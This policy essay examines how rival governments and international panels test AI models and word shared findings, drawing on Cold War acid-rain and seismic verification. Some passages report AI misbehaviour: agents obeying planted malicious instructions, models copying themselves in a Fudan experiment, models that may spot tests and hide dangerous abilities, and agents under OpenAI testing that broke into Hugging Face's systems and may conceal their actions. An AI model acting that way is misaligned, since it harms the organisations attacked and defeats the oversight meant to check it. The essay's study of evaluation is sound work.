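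The charge is partly fair. The panel took its main chart of benchmark scores from Epoch AI, an independent research group, so the scores were not simply figures from company announcements. But OpenAI paid for the creation of FrontierMath, one of the three benchmarks in the chart, and had access to most of its problems. The panel could reply that evidence with no link to developers is scarce, and its report does call for standardised third-party testing, as in the pharmaceutical and aircraft industries. That scarcity would justify using the figures, but not leaving readers to work out where they came from. The panel could follow AMAP's practice of grading data and mark whether each finding came from a test run by the developer, by an outsider with the developer's help, or by an outsider alone.

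### American tests of Chinese models

Governments have begun to produce their own evidence about each other's models. In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published a comparison of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model solved over 20 percent more software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

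DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests that used a common technique for getting round safeguards (a "jailbreak"), compared with 8 percent for the American models. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task.

The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the results as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said they showed that "American AI dominates". In one test, DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models did. The published findings include no matching test for misleading claims by the US government, so the choice of tests favoured the American side even if every count was correct.

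The next DeepSeek test shows how much the choice of benchmarks can matter. In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind the leading American models. DeepSeek's own figures put the gap at about two months. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* explains the method, which adapts a way of scoring school exams. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of solving the task is

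p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A computer then finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the results. On the published scale, a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek's model scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds. GPT-5.5 would therefore solve a task about 93 percent of the time if DeepSeek's model solves it half the time.

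The two models did much the same on several well-known public tests and very differently on two whose questions are not public:

| Benchmark | Questions public? | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Yes | 96% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | Yes | 100% | 97% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | Yes | 81% | 74% |
| PortBench (software) | No | 78% | 44% |
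| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (abstract puzzles) | No | 79% | 46% |

DeepSeek's training data may have included some of the public questions, or DeepSeek may have reported the benchmarks that suited it. The private tests may also require different skills. CAISI sensibly chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA-Diamond score to rule out errors in its setup. But it built PortBench itself and has not released the questions, so nobody in China can repeat that test. Secret questions make a benchmark more reliable because a model cannot have memorised the answers, but they also make the score harder for a rival to believe.

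CAISI has published findings that do not suit the US government. The 2025 evaluation reported that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than a comparable American one, but by 2026 DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper on five of the seven benchmarks compared. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) described the Chinese model as probably the most capable open-weight model in the world at its release, with overall ability close to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older. GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models, but it seemed to resist jailbreaks better than other Chinese open-weight models.

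In July 2026 CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, on a network with no active defenders. The institutes called the results preliminary. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run, and their overall cyber score came from one benchmark of 41 tasks.

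These measurements look sound, but CAISI's official duties will make them hard for Chinese officials to accept. The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to NIST, its duties include assessing "adversary" systems and helping to "ensure U.S. dominance" of international standards.

China's government does not appear to have challenged the CAISI measurements in detail. When journalists asked about a separate American programme that tested Chinese models for ideological bias, an embassy spokesperson spoke instead about China's own approach to AI, according to The Standard's *US scrutinizes Chinese AI for ideological bias memo shows*. In July 2026 China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM, accused Washington of politicising technology and stigmatising Chinese companies, but it was responding to a charge that those companies had copied American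 models by training on the models' outputs.

### Chinese tests of American models

Chinese researchers also test American models, though usually alongside Chinese ones and without a ministry announcing which country's models did better. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai gave two open-weight models the tools to control a computer and told them to copy themselves. Meta's Llama succeeded in half of the trials and Alibaba's Qwen in 90 percent, which made the American model look less worrying. The experiment showed that a model could make a working copy of itself when the researchers had given it access to its own files, which is much easier than escaping a company's security.

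In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, the Shanghai AI Laboratory (2025) tested American and Chinese models for dangers that included cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and deception. It set a yellow line for early warning and a red line for intolerable risk. No model crossed a red line, but several crossed yellow ones, most often for persuasion and manipulation. Western institutes test for similar dangers, which suggests that the two sides could agree on what to measure.

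For now, a rival can check evidence about Chinese models more easily than evidence about American ones. China's leading developers have released many of their best models as open weights, so an American institute can run them on its own machines without permission. The strongest American models are closed, and their developers do not offer them in China. For the Kimi K3 comparison, CAISI and UK AISI used American closed models with the outer layer of safeguards switched off to measure their maximum capabilities. Chinese researchers have no comparable access.

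### The June 2026 export-control order

Friendly testers can also lose access. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the Department of Commerce barred the company from giving any foreign national access to that model or a related one, Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign staff, and the company responded by switching both models off for everyone, Fortune (2026) reported. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes such controls on models, and on access to them, as unprecedented.

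Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details. Anthropic believed officials had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5. It had reviewed a demonstration and judged the technique exposed only minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. An assessment panel could not have decided between the two accounts, because the government had not published its evidence.

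The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that Fable 5 would return worldwide the next day. Meanwhile, the US government had asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

Such an order interrupts outside testing. UK AISI had helped to test Fable's safeguards before its launch, but under the order its non-American staff could have continued only with an American licence. University researchers, including Americans, also lost access if they used ordinary customer accounts. No outside tester could repeat an earlier test to check a surprising result. If reporting a flaw can lead to a product being withdrawn overnight, developers also have a reason to be more careful about whom they invite to look for flaws.

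The shutdown lasted only 18 days, so it probably did little direct damage to research, but it had a lasting effect on whether foreign institutes can count on access. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September, it had not given UK AISI the model to test beforehand, although similar American organisations had received it, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* describes how the EU's cybersecurity agency began testing the older Mythos 5 that month after long negotiations. The British government replied that its institute had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. UK AISI's exclusion from Anthropic's models was also temporary, and in December it reported results from a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2.

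*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British security think tank RUSI, raises more concern about an American executive order issued in early June. The order invites developers to show the government certain models before anyone else sees them, and the threshold for which models it covers is secret. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, has legal powers, set out publicly, to demand information and run its own evaluations. RUSI notes that developers are reluctant to open their models to the office because it is also their regulator, and that neither side has settled how much access is enough.

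### Joint tests and resident evaluators

Ten governments launched a network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States. The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science. According to NIST, it has published a list of key practices and open questions about measuring AI.

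Its joint tests have shown why a common procedure is necessary. In an exercise published in 2025, members tested two models in ten languages, including Mandarin and Farsi. Safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English, and the AI systems that graded the answers made enough mistakes that people had to check the grades. An institute that tested only in English, or trusted the automatic grading, would have reported different results for the same model.

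China was not among the network's founders. Its counterpart to CAISI and UK AISI is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which the Carnegie Endowment has studied. The association links existing universities and laboratories and mainly represents China abroad, so it is less of a testing body than the other two. Even so, agreement among the network's members proves less because they include no rival states. If ten friendly governments get the same score for a Chinese model, they have ruled out many technical errors, but others may still suspect that they share an interest in the result.

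Companies have recently given some outsiders much more access. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from METR, a non-profit that measures AI abilities, had access much like that of its employees. It compared them to bank examiners who work inside the bank. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their reports but cannot veto them. Its other evaluators get less access and weaker rights to publish. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes work by METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These groups publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

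METR, Transluce and Goodfire are based in California, and Apollo Research is based in London. Their access is an improvement for an assessment panel, because they can check things that a developer would otherwise only assert. It helps less with governments that distrust the United States and the UK, because those governments have no evaluator of their own inside either company. An order like the one in June could also end access for Apollo's British staff, and even for the American groups' foreign employees.

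According to NIST, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, by the time it announced its renegotiated agreements with developers. An international panel can cite only the evaluations that CAISI publishes.

### How EMEP worked around missing Soviet data

Cold War scientists faced a similar problem when they began to trace acid rain across Europe. The European Monitoring and Evaluation Programme (EMEP) started in the late 1970s under a UN commission that included both blocs. Scandinavian governments wanted to know whose sulphur was killing fish in their lakes. To find out, scientists needed to know how much each country emitted and where. But the Soviet Union was unwilling to publish a detailed map of its emissions, which would also have shown where its industry was.

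The 1979 Geneva convention on air pollution let governments take part without revealing what went on inside their territory. Under Article 8, they could share either their emissions for each square of a map grid or the amount of pollution crossing their borders. The 1985 sulphur protocol kept this choice, requiring a 30 percent cut in either national emissions or the flow across borders.

EMEP then combined sulphur measurements, wind data from weather services, and modelling. Stations in many countries measured sulphur in air and rain, and a centre in Norway coordinated their methods and compared their laboratories' results. Two modelling centres, in Oslo and Moscow, calculated how pollution travelled and how much of it came down in each country.

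The measurements also helped check what governments reported. Suppose a country reports emitting 100,000 tonnes of sulphur, and the model then predicts 4 micrograms per cubic metre at a station just across the border. If the station keeps measuring 6, and no other source explains the difference, true emissions may be nearer 150,000 tonnes. The error could also lie in the weather data or the model's chemistry, so differences in the same direction at many stations are stronger evidence of underreporting than a difference at one.

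EMEP could do this because wind carried Soviet sulphur into neighbouring countries, which could measure it on their own territory. The Soviet Union could check their calculations at its own modelling centre.

### How seismologists prepared for the test ban

The Group of Scientific Experts had to deal with military secrets directly. The Geneva disarmament conference set it up in 1976, after Sweden proposed it, to design a worldwide system to detect underground nuclear explosions. Governments appointed the experts, who included Americans and Soviets. Their mandate excluded the most political question, whether the system would be good enough to verify a ban. They only had to work out which stations to use, what data to exchange and how to process the data.

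The physics favoured them. An explosion sends out fast pressure waves and slower shear waves, and the delay between the two gives the distance to the source. If the waves travel at 8 and 4.5 kilometres per second, a delay of 60 seconds means

distance = 60 / (1/4.5 − 1/8) ≈ 617 km

Three stations that each estimate their distance from a seismic event can roughly locate it, and the relative strength of different types of wave helps to tell an explosion from an earthquake. If a government closed its own stations, the waves would still reach those in neighbouring countries.

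The group first agreed on formats and procedures, then tested them. In 1984, countries exchanged basic readings, such as wave arrival times, over the telecommunications network of the world's weather services. In 1991 they also exchanged full recordings, which experimental data centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Washington processed in parallel. A third trial began in 1995 with a single prototype centre near Washington. Much of this design went into the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996. The treaty's data centre sends all member states the recordings and a list of events, and each government decides for itself whether an event was a nuclear test.

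The experts kept working after the negotiations between the United States, the Soviet Union and the UK broke off in 1980, so a tested method was ready when governments wanted a treaty again. The method did not bring about the treaty, which came only after the Cold War ended, and it has not brought the treaty into force.

### What a common method for AI could look like

American and Chinese institutes could start with a trial on open-weight models from both countries, since neither side needs permission to run them.

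- *Settings.* Both institutes fix the instructions, tools and computing budget for each test. NIST says its scores on one software benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of such settings.
- *Questions.* Each side writes half of the tasks and keeps them secret until the test. Beforehand it publishes a digital fingerprint of them, so that it cannot change them later without the other noticing.
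- *Running.* Each institute runs the complete test on its own computers, as the four seismic centres processed the same recordings.
- *Results.* They publish the scores and the full records, and each government draws its own conclusions about the danger.

Some difference between the institutes' scores would be normal. Suppose each institute draws 400 tasks at random from the same large pool, and the model's true success rate is 60 percent. About 95 percent of the time, their scores would differ by no more than about 7 percentage points. Chance could easily explain a gap of 4 points, but a gap of 15 would be a reason to look for a difference in their procedures.

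Trade secrets are the first obstacle to going further. Sulphur and seismic waves cross borders, where other states can measure them, but testers can learn what a closed model can do only by giving it tasks, and its developer can refuse to let them. Companies have commercial reasons to protect their weights and security reasons to keep rivals away from them. Software that lets testers question a model without seeing it or revealing the questions to its owner might help, and CAISI has signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops such software. But both governments would still have to trust that the company had connected the model it actually uses.

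Classification would rule out some joint tests. Seismologists could share a recording of an explosion without helping anyone build a bomb, but a detailed test of whether a model can help make a pathogen may itself contain dangerous information. The best questions may also come from secret weapons research. Institutes could more safely compare how often a model's safeguards block harmful requests, but that would not measure its underlying knowledge.

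Unlike earthquakes, AI models can also change their behaviour when tested. The UN AI Panel warns that some models recognise tests and could hide dangerous abilities, either on their own or on instruction. A hostile government could in principle train a model to do this. Private test questions would not solve the problem, so testers would need to examine the model's internal workings. For a closed model, that again requires the developer's cooperation.

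The pace of AI development may be the hardest obstacle. The seismologists had twenty years to refine a method for a kind of event that did not change. CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 about three weeks after the model came out and published the summary on 17 July 2026. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 four weeks later, on 14 August. An agreed procedure could still work for new models if the institutes kept renewing the questions, but any score would soon be out of date.

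A shared method would therefore work best on open-weight models, which trail the strongest closed ones by some months but can still pose serious dangers. According to NIST, Kimi K3 completed the 32-step network attack after four closed models had done so, and Moonshot had announced that it would release Kimi K3's weights within days.

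## Writing findings when the participants disagree

American and Chinese testers could agree that a model had completed one simulated network attack in ten attempts, as Kimi K3 did, and still disagree about how to report it. "The model can carry out a full attack" and "the model usually fails" are both true, but a minister who reads only the summary will draw very different conclusions from each. Whoever decides the final wording therefore has a good deal of power.

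### Who has the last word

The procedures for the AI Safety Report, which the UK government published in February 2024, require the Expert Advisory Panel to meet at least twice while the writers prepare a report. The secretariat collects comments from the panel's nominees and coordinates the edits. The chair tries to bring the nominees to a consensus and makes the decision if they can't reach one. The nominees then see a near-final version, and any who still disagree may have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix.

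The document limits these detailed rules to the two versions of the first report and calls for a review before any further report. In July 2025, while the second edition was being prepared, the UK government's page listed only one change since 2024, a new list of panel members, and still described the right to record dissent. Only nominees have that right, so the United States, which had no nominee for the 2026 edition, could not record an objection in the report.

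The UN AI Panel's members control their own text. The panel's findings are "not subject to UN review or approval", according to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). For the July report, three people from the UN's university supported the drafting and editing, and nine from other UN bodies served as rapporteurs, but the drafting staff answered to the panel on content.

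The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes the July text as a "broad consensus" and says that no member is expected to endorse every point. It took this disclaimer almost word for word from *Governing AI for Humanity*, the 2024 report in which the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence proposed creating the panel, but changed "majority consensus" to "broad consensus". Both disclaimers contain the phrase "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", presumably a mistake for "unanimous". Neither gives a threshold, so a broad consensus could mean that 39 of the 40 members agreed, or only 25.

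Governments agree on the outline of each IPCC report and nominate authors, who write the chapters and revise them after reviews by other experts and by governments. Government delegates then meet the authors and approve the summary for policymakers line by line, by consensus. The authors can reject wording that contradicts their chapters. *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues, 2025) says this process secures the support of 195 governments but slows the work and brings political negotiation into a scientific text.

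| | AI Safety Report | UN AI Panel | IPCC summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who drafts | Writers whom the chair picks | The 40 members, with UN staff | Expert authors |
| What governments do | Their nominees comment on drafts | Nothing before publication | Comment, then approve each line |
| Who has the last word | The chair | The members | Governments, by consensus |
| Dissent | Footnote or appendix, for nominees | No rule in the July report | Recorded on request |

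### What approval does to a text

In April 2014, governments met in Berlin to approve the IPCC's "Summary for Policymakers" on ways to cut emissions, while also negotiating what became the Paris Agreement. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, described the meeting in an open letter to its organisers. He wrote that delegates would accept only text that made no government uncomfortable, and that they cut almost 75 percent of the section on his subject. He suggested renaming the document the "Summary by Policymakers". Governments also removed graphs that sorted countries' emissions by income group, which could have affected the argument over who should cut most. The full report kept the analysis and data that governments had removed from the summary.

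Stavins did not accuse the delegates of bad faith, since their job was to defend national interests. Berlin was also not typical. *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) compared drafts with approved texts and found that government review generally made the summaries longer. But some of the researchers had helped to run an IPCC working group, and a longer text can be weaker if the additions are mostly qualifications. Still, the two accounts are consistent if approval does the most damage to findings that bear directly on a live negotiation. For AI, those would include findings on computing power, export controls and the safety of a named country's models.

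Approval binds governments only loosely. In October 2018 they approved an IPCC report on 1.5 °C of warming. Two months later, at UN climate talks in Poland, the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" it. The United States has since decided to leave the IPCC. Approving a sentence does make it harder for a government to dismiss it later as a rival's invention, and Velasco and colleagues credit IPCC assessments with providing the scientific basis for the Paris Agreement. These benefits matter between rivals, but they probably don't justify giving each government a veto.

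### A council that could outvote a major power

In *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) tried to keep governments involved without giving them a veto. They proposed that the General Assembly elect a council of 40 states for three years, normally including the leading AI countries. A separate committee of 15 to 20 experts with no current ties to industry or government would write the annual report.

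The experts' wording would stand unless two-thirds of the council voted to change it. Any state could add a dissenting footnote, much as governments attach reservations to treaties. The council would also approve the whole report, by consensus if possible and otherwise by a two-thirds vote.

Suppose the experts write that nobody can recall an open-weight model after release, and that users can remove its safeguards. Suppose China then rejects the finding because its companies lead in such models and it expects others to use the finding against those companies. If all 40 states vote, two-thirds is 27 votes.

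- *To add a footnote*, China needs no allies.
- *To change the sentence*, it needs 26.
- *To stop the whole report*, it needs 13, because the other 26 states would then be one short of two-thirds.

Under the IPCC's rules, China could hold up the sentence on its own. In the AI Safety Report, China's nominee could object and ask for a footnote. On the UN AI Panel, the Chinese government has no formal way to intervene. The two Chinese members could argue against the sentence, but readers would not learn whether they had.

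The power to block the whole report is the weak point in the proposal. A state with 13 allies could not rewrite a finding directly, but it could threaten to block the whole report until the others softened the finding. Morse and colleagues do not say what happens to a report that fails. The simplest fix would be to let the council vote only on amendments, and publish the experts' text if none passes. The proposal offers some protection because the experts' working groups would already have published their reports as preliminary drafts, so readers could see what the council had taken out.

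Two-thirds majorities could also overrule good science. The bloc that Oweke represented has 134 of the UN's 193 members. If the council had the same proportions, the bloc would hold about 28 seats, one more than it would need to rewrite a finding without any rich country's vote. The bloc is unlikely to vote together on most questions about AI. But the United States, which was joined by only one other country when it voted against the panel's members in February 2026, would surely consider the risk of being outvoted before joining.

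The proposal is therefore better at protecting a report against a major power than at keeping that power involved. Allowing only footnotes would be safer than allowing footnotes and amendments, because a footnote lets an unhappy government show its citizens that it objected without changing the finding.

### Consensus among forty experts

The UN AI Panel describes its job as documenting scientific "consensus and disagreements". In July 2026, Tucker and colleagues complained that the panel had played down the disagreements. They argued that forty experts from many disciplines and regions are bound to disagree, and that an independent panel is valuable because it can show where. They asked the panel to explain publicly what counts as consensus and how it treats minority positions, and to publish summaries of its meetings and its replies to outside experts.

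The panel was more open about uncertainty than this suggests. Its July report lists seven areas in which it could not draw confident conclusions. For example, the panel explains that productivity forecasts diverge because economists make different assumptions about how quickly firms will adopt AI and how many new tasks it will create. But that disagreement is in the published research, and the report doesn't show where the panel's 40 members themselves disagreed, so the criticism holds on this point.

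The panel may have more to disagree about than climate scientists do. Bengio has acknowledged that there is more consensus in climate science than in AI research, according to Digital Watch's *Why science metters in global AI governance*.

A short text that everyone accepts is a defensible choice. If American, Chinese and Russian members have all signed it, none of their governments can easily dismiss it as the work of foreigners. A formal right to dissent could also expose some members to pressure from their governments. A member who can only accept or resist a shared text may quietly accept a finding that is awkward for their government. If the panel publishes minority statements, that government can ask why the member didn't write one. Publishing vote counts without names would reduce this pressure, though a count of 38 to 2 would lead people to guess the dissenters' nationalities.

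Wording that 40 people can accept may tell a government very little. A panel could partly avoid this problem by agreeing on a page or two for ministers and setting out the disputes in the body of the report, with the evidence for each side. Members who disagreed could then argue about the evidence in a chapter, which is less conspicuous than refusing to sign the report.

Whatever the panel chooses, it has to write the rules itself, and Oweke assigns that job to the two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs. In October, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) still listed the panel's "structural opacity" among their four main complaints in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*.

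### Confidence levels and minority statements

The IPCC uses two scales to show how sure its authors are of a finding. *Confidence* runs from very low to very high and depends on how strong the evidence is and how much experts agree. Authors use *likelihood* when they can put a probability on a result. "Likely" means at least 66 percent, "very likely" at least 90 percent and "virtually certain" at least 99 percent.

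The UN AI Panel's first thematic brief, a short report on a single subject, shows where such labels would help. The panel published it on 21 September, after AI agents that OpenAI was testing in the summer of 2026 broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the United Nations press release, the "immediate lesson" is that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. The panel worries more that current training methods can give agents goals that nobody intended, and that such agents may deliberately break safety rules and cover it up.

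Tucker and colleagues object that the panel treated the break-in mainly as a fault in the model, when it was a failure of oversight by a company. This is somewhat unfair to the release, which puts the security failure first. But the release goes on to declare that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", with no indication of how many members believe it or how strongly. One finding from the brief could take several forms. The wording here is invented, apart from some phrases in the first row:

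| Form | The finding |
|---|---|
| Plain consensus | Current training methods can lead AI agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal their actions. |
| Confidence levels | AI agents under test broke into another company's systems (very high confidence). Weak security made this possible (high confidence). Training had given the agents goals that their developer did not intend (medium confidence, because experts interpret the evidence differently). |
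| Minority statement | The plain finding, then: "Four of the 40 members disagree. They think weak security and poor supervision are enough to explain the incident, and that the published records do not show what goals the agents had." |
| Government footnote | The plain finding, then: "State X does not accept this sentence." |
| Line-by-line approval | In some circumstances, AI agents may act in ways that their developers did not intend. |

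Adding confidence levels splits one claim into three and lets the reader see that the dispute is over the third. A government that doubts the panel's view of training could still act on the first two. The minority statement gives a reason that other scientists can check, and new records from OpenAI might settle the question. The government's footnote gives no reason. Organizers who allow such footnotes should ask for the evidence behind them and keep them separate from the experts' dissents, because a state's refusal to accept a finding is not a scientific result. The last version would offend nobody, but officials could not act on it.

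Readers often misunderstand these labels. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014), in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, tested people in 24 countries and 17 languages. Readers tended to interpret the IPCC's phrases as closer to 50 percent than the IPCC intended, and they understood them more accurately when the numbers appeared beside the words. An AI assessment for readers of English, Mandarin and Russian should therefore print the numbers wherever it has them.

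An assessment often won't have calculated probabilities behind its confidence labels, since nobody can calculate the probability of a kind of accident that has happened once or twice. "Medium confidence" is then the authors' judgement, and rival states may argue over the label instead of the wording of the finding. Even so, a dispute over "medium" or "high" is narrower than one over whether the finding should appear.

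### Leaving out policy advice

All three bodies have promised not to tell governments what to do, a practice older than any of them. A UN committee has assessed the effects of atomic radiation since 1955 and leaves safety standards to others, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency. Velasco and colleagues credit this separation with helping the committee keep its scientific authority for nearly seven decades, including most of the Cold War.

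The rule against recommending policies lets a government accept that a danger exists without accepting a rival's preferred remedy. It also keeps the most divisive arguments out of the drafting. In 2004, the Arctic Council's members fought over recommendations but did not dispute the science in the climate assessment. The drawback is that the assessment may leave out questions officials need help with. The radiation committee, for example, cannot address economic effects, the benefits of a technology or the choice between policies.

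The rule also does not make a text neutral. *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) argues that the panel slipped into politics by defining AI as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act", which leaves out the people who design and train them. Salvaggio traces the same drift through official definitions since 2019, and notes that the panel elsewhere blames design and deployment decisions for most harm. Given that passage, "erases" in the title is too strong, but he is right that a definition can favour one policy over another without recommending anything.

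The July report by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also comes close to giving advice when it calls a platform at the UN "one promising option" for regular talks between governments, scientists and AI developers. Because the UN created the panel, this will not reassure a government that already thinks the UN is overreaching. At the launch, Guterres drew his own lesson from the findings and told governments "do not wait", according to the United Nations transcript. He was free to do so because the rule doesn't cover the Secretary-General, but anyone who heard his remarks alongside the panel's findings could easily take his message for the panel's.

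A panel can help officials without breaking the rule by setting out the consequences of each option. Governments can then use the same findings even if they weigh those consequences differently. For instance, the panel could report that publishing a model's weights lets outsiders study the model and adapt it to local languages, and that the release cannot be reversed.

### Speed against review

According to Oweke, IPCC assessments take six to seven years and those of its biodiversity counterpart take three, which leaves time for extensive review of the drafts. AI assessments cannot take that long. In July the UN AI Panel cited an estimate that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. At those rates, the tasks would become 3.3 to 8 times longer between annual reports and more than a thousand times longer over a six-year cycle. METR's newer figure for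 the doubling time, from November 2026, is about 3.6 months.

The panel had three months for the July report, and in that time it met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times by video. It describes the result as a basis for "wider consultation with external experts", which suggests that most of the outside review was still to come. The September brief appeared as an "advance unedited version" to be ready when world leaders met in New York. Oweke says briefs of this kind get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports. The press release for the September brief prints the same sentence from a panel member twice, a harmless error that suggests haste.

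Working fast also changes which evidence the writers can use. The AI Safety Report's procedures allow sources that have not been peer reviewed, because the field moves too quickly to wait for review. The writers then have to do some of the checking that a journal's reviewers would have done, with less time to do it. Line-by-line approval would be very hard to fit into this timetable, which is one reason Morse and colleagues preferred voting to consensus.

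A panel can recover some of the lost review by checking its work after publication. Under the Morse proposal, working groups would publish a report and an update each year, along with shorter reports on urgent subjects. Each would be published as a preliminary draft and become final after the expert committee had examined it. The annual report would then draw on all of them, so other experts would review an important claim at least twice.

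The UN AI Panel could do something similar without new powers. It could mark each brief as preliminary, date its confidence levels and invite objections. In its 2027 report, the panel could then list the main claims of the September brief and state which it had kept, changed or withdrawn. Governments that distrust the panel would at least have a record of its mistakes to judge it by.

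## Keeping an assessment going when relations break down

The UN AI Panel can correct its findings in 2027 only if it still has staff, money and members then. The Arctic Council had no rule for working without meetings when its members fell out in March 2022, and they took almost two years to agree to hold video calls. The two AI assessments are younger and have not faced a crisis that large.

### Who runs the AI assessments and who pays for them

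The secretariat of the International AI Safety Report is based at UK AISI, the British testing institute. The 2026 edition by Bengio and colleagues lists nine staff there and others at Mila, the AI institute in Quebec that Bengio founded. When the UK published the 2025 edition, also by Bengio and colleagues, it promised to provide the secretariat "until a suitable long-term international home is agreed". A year later, a press release for the International AI Safety Report (2026) still placed the secretariat at UK AISI. The arrangement gives the writers expert support, but a single British spending decision could end it.

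Amandeep Gill, who heads the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, coordinates the UN AI Panel's secretariat. The United Nations says the secretariat also draws on staff from its telecommunications agency and UNESCO. In the resolution creating the panel, the UN General Assembly offered it support only "within existing resources" and encouraged governments, companies and foundations to contribute, provided the contributions are public.

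In its July 2026 report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI thanked four donors: Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropy that eBay's founder set up. Tucker and colleagues object that the report gives no amounts or conditions and does not separate money from help in kind. With four donors, at least one must provide a quarter or more of the total, so losing a single donor could hurt, but outsiders can't tell how much.

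| | AI Safety Report | UN AI Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Host | UK AISI, with some staff at Mila | UN technology office |
| Support | UK government provides the secretariat | Existing UN resources and four named donors |
| How people meet | Nominees meet at least twice per report | Mostly by video |
| Level at which rivals meet | Government nominees, many of them officials | Experts serving as individuals |

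Tucker and colleagues also want a firewall between the panel's scientific work and its secretariat, because the technology office has its own policy mandate. It would also help in a crisis. The resolution covers, in the same paragraph, support for the panel and for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the yearly government meeting that receives the panel's report. If the same staff serve both, a boycott of the Dialogue could disrupt the experts' work.

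The panel's habit of meeting by video should help it keep working during a travel ban. But the resolution sets no quorum and has no procedure for replacing a member who resigns or whose government stops them from taking part.

### What is due in 2027

The panel's next annual report is due in time for the second Dialogue, according to the web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) places the Dialogue in New York on 3–4 May 2027. The UN ambassadors of South Korea and of Saint Kitts and Nevis will chair it and must also hold talks among governments to agree on priorities for AI governance, which will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact in September.

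At that review the General Assembly may decide whether the panel continues in its present form. The resolution sets no end date for the panel, so it should be able to carry on for a while if governments can't agree on anything. A harder deadline comes later, when the members' terms expire. Leila Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington, says the terms run from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029. All 40 seats fall vacant on the same day, so a dispute over the next list of members could leave the panel with none. The Assembly could avoid this by giving some members longer terms, so that only a third of the seats came up at once.

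No resolution guarantees another edition of the AI Safety Report. Its future depends on the UK's promise, Bengio's willingness to continue, and governments still wanting it.

### One scientist in charge of both

Bengio chairs the AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN AI Panel. According to Mila, his institute, several other people there also contributed to the panel's July report. If he fell ill, lost the confidence of a major government or had too much to do, both assessments would suffer.

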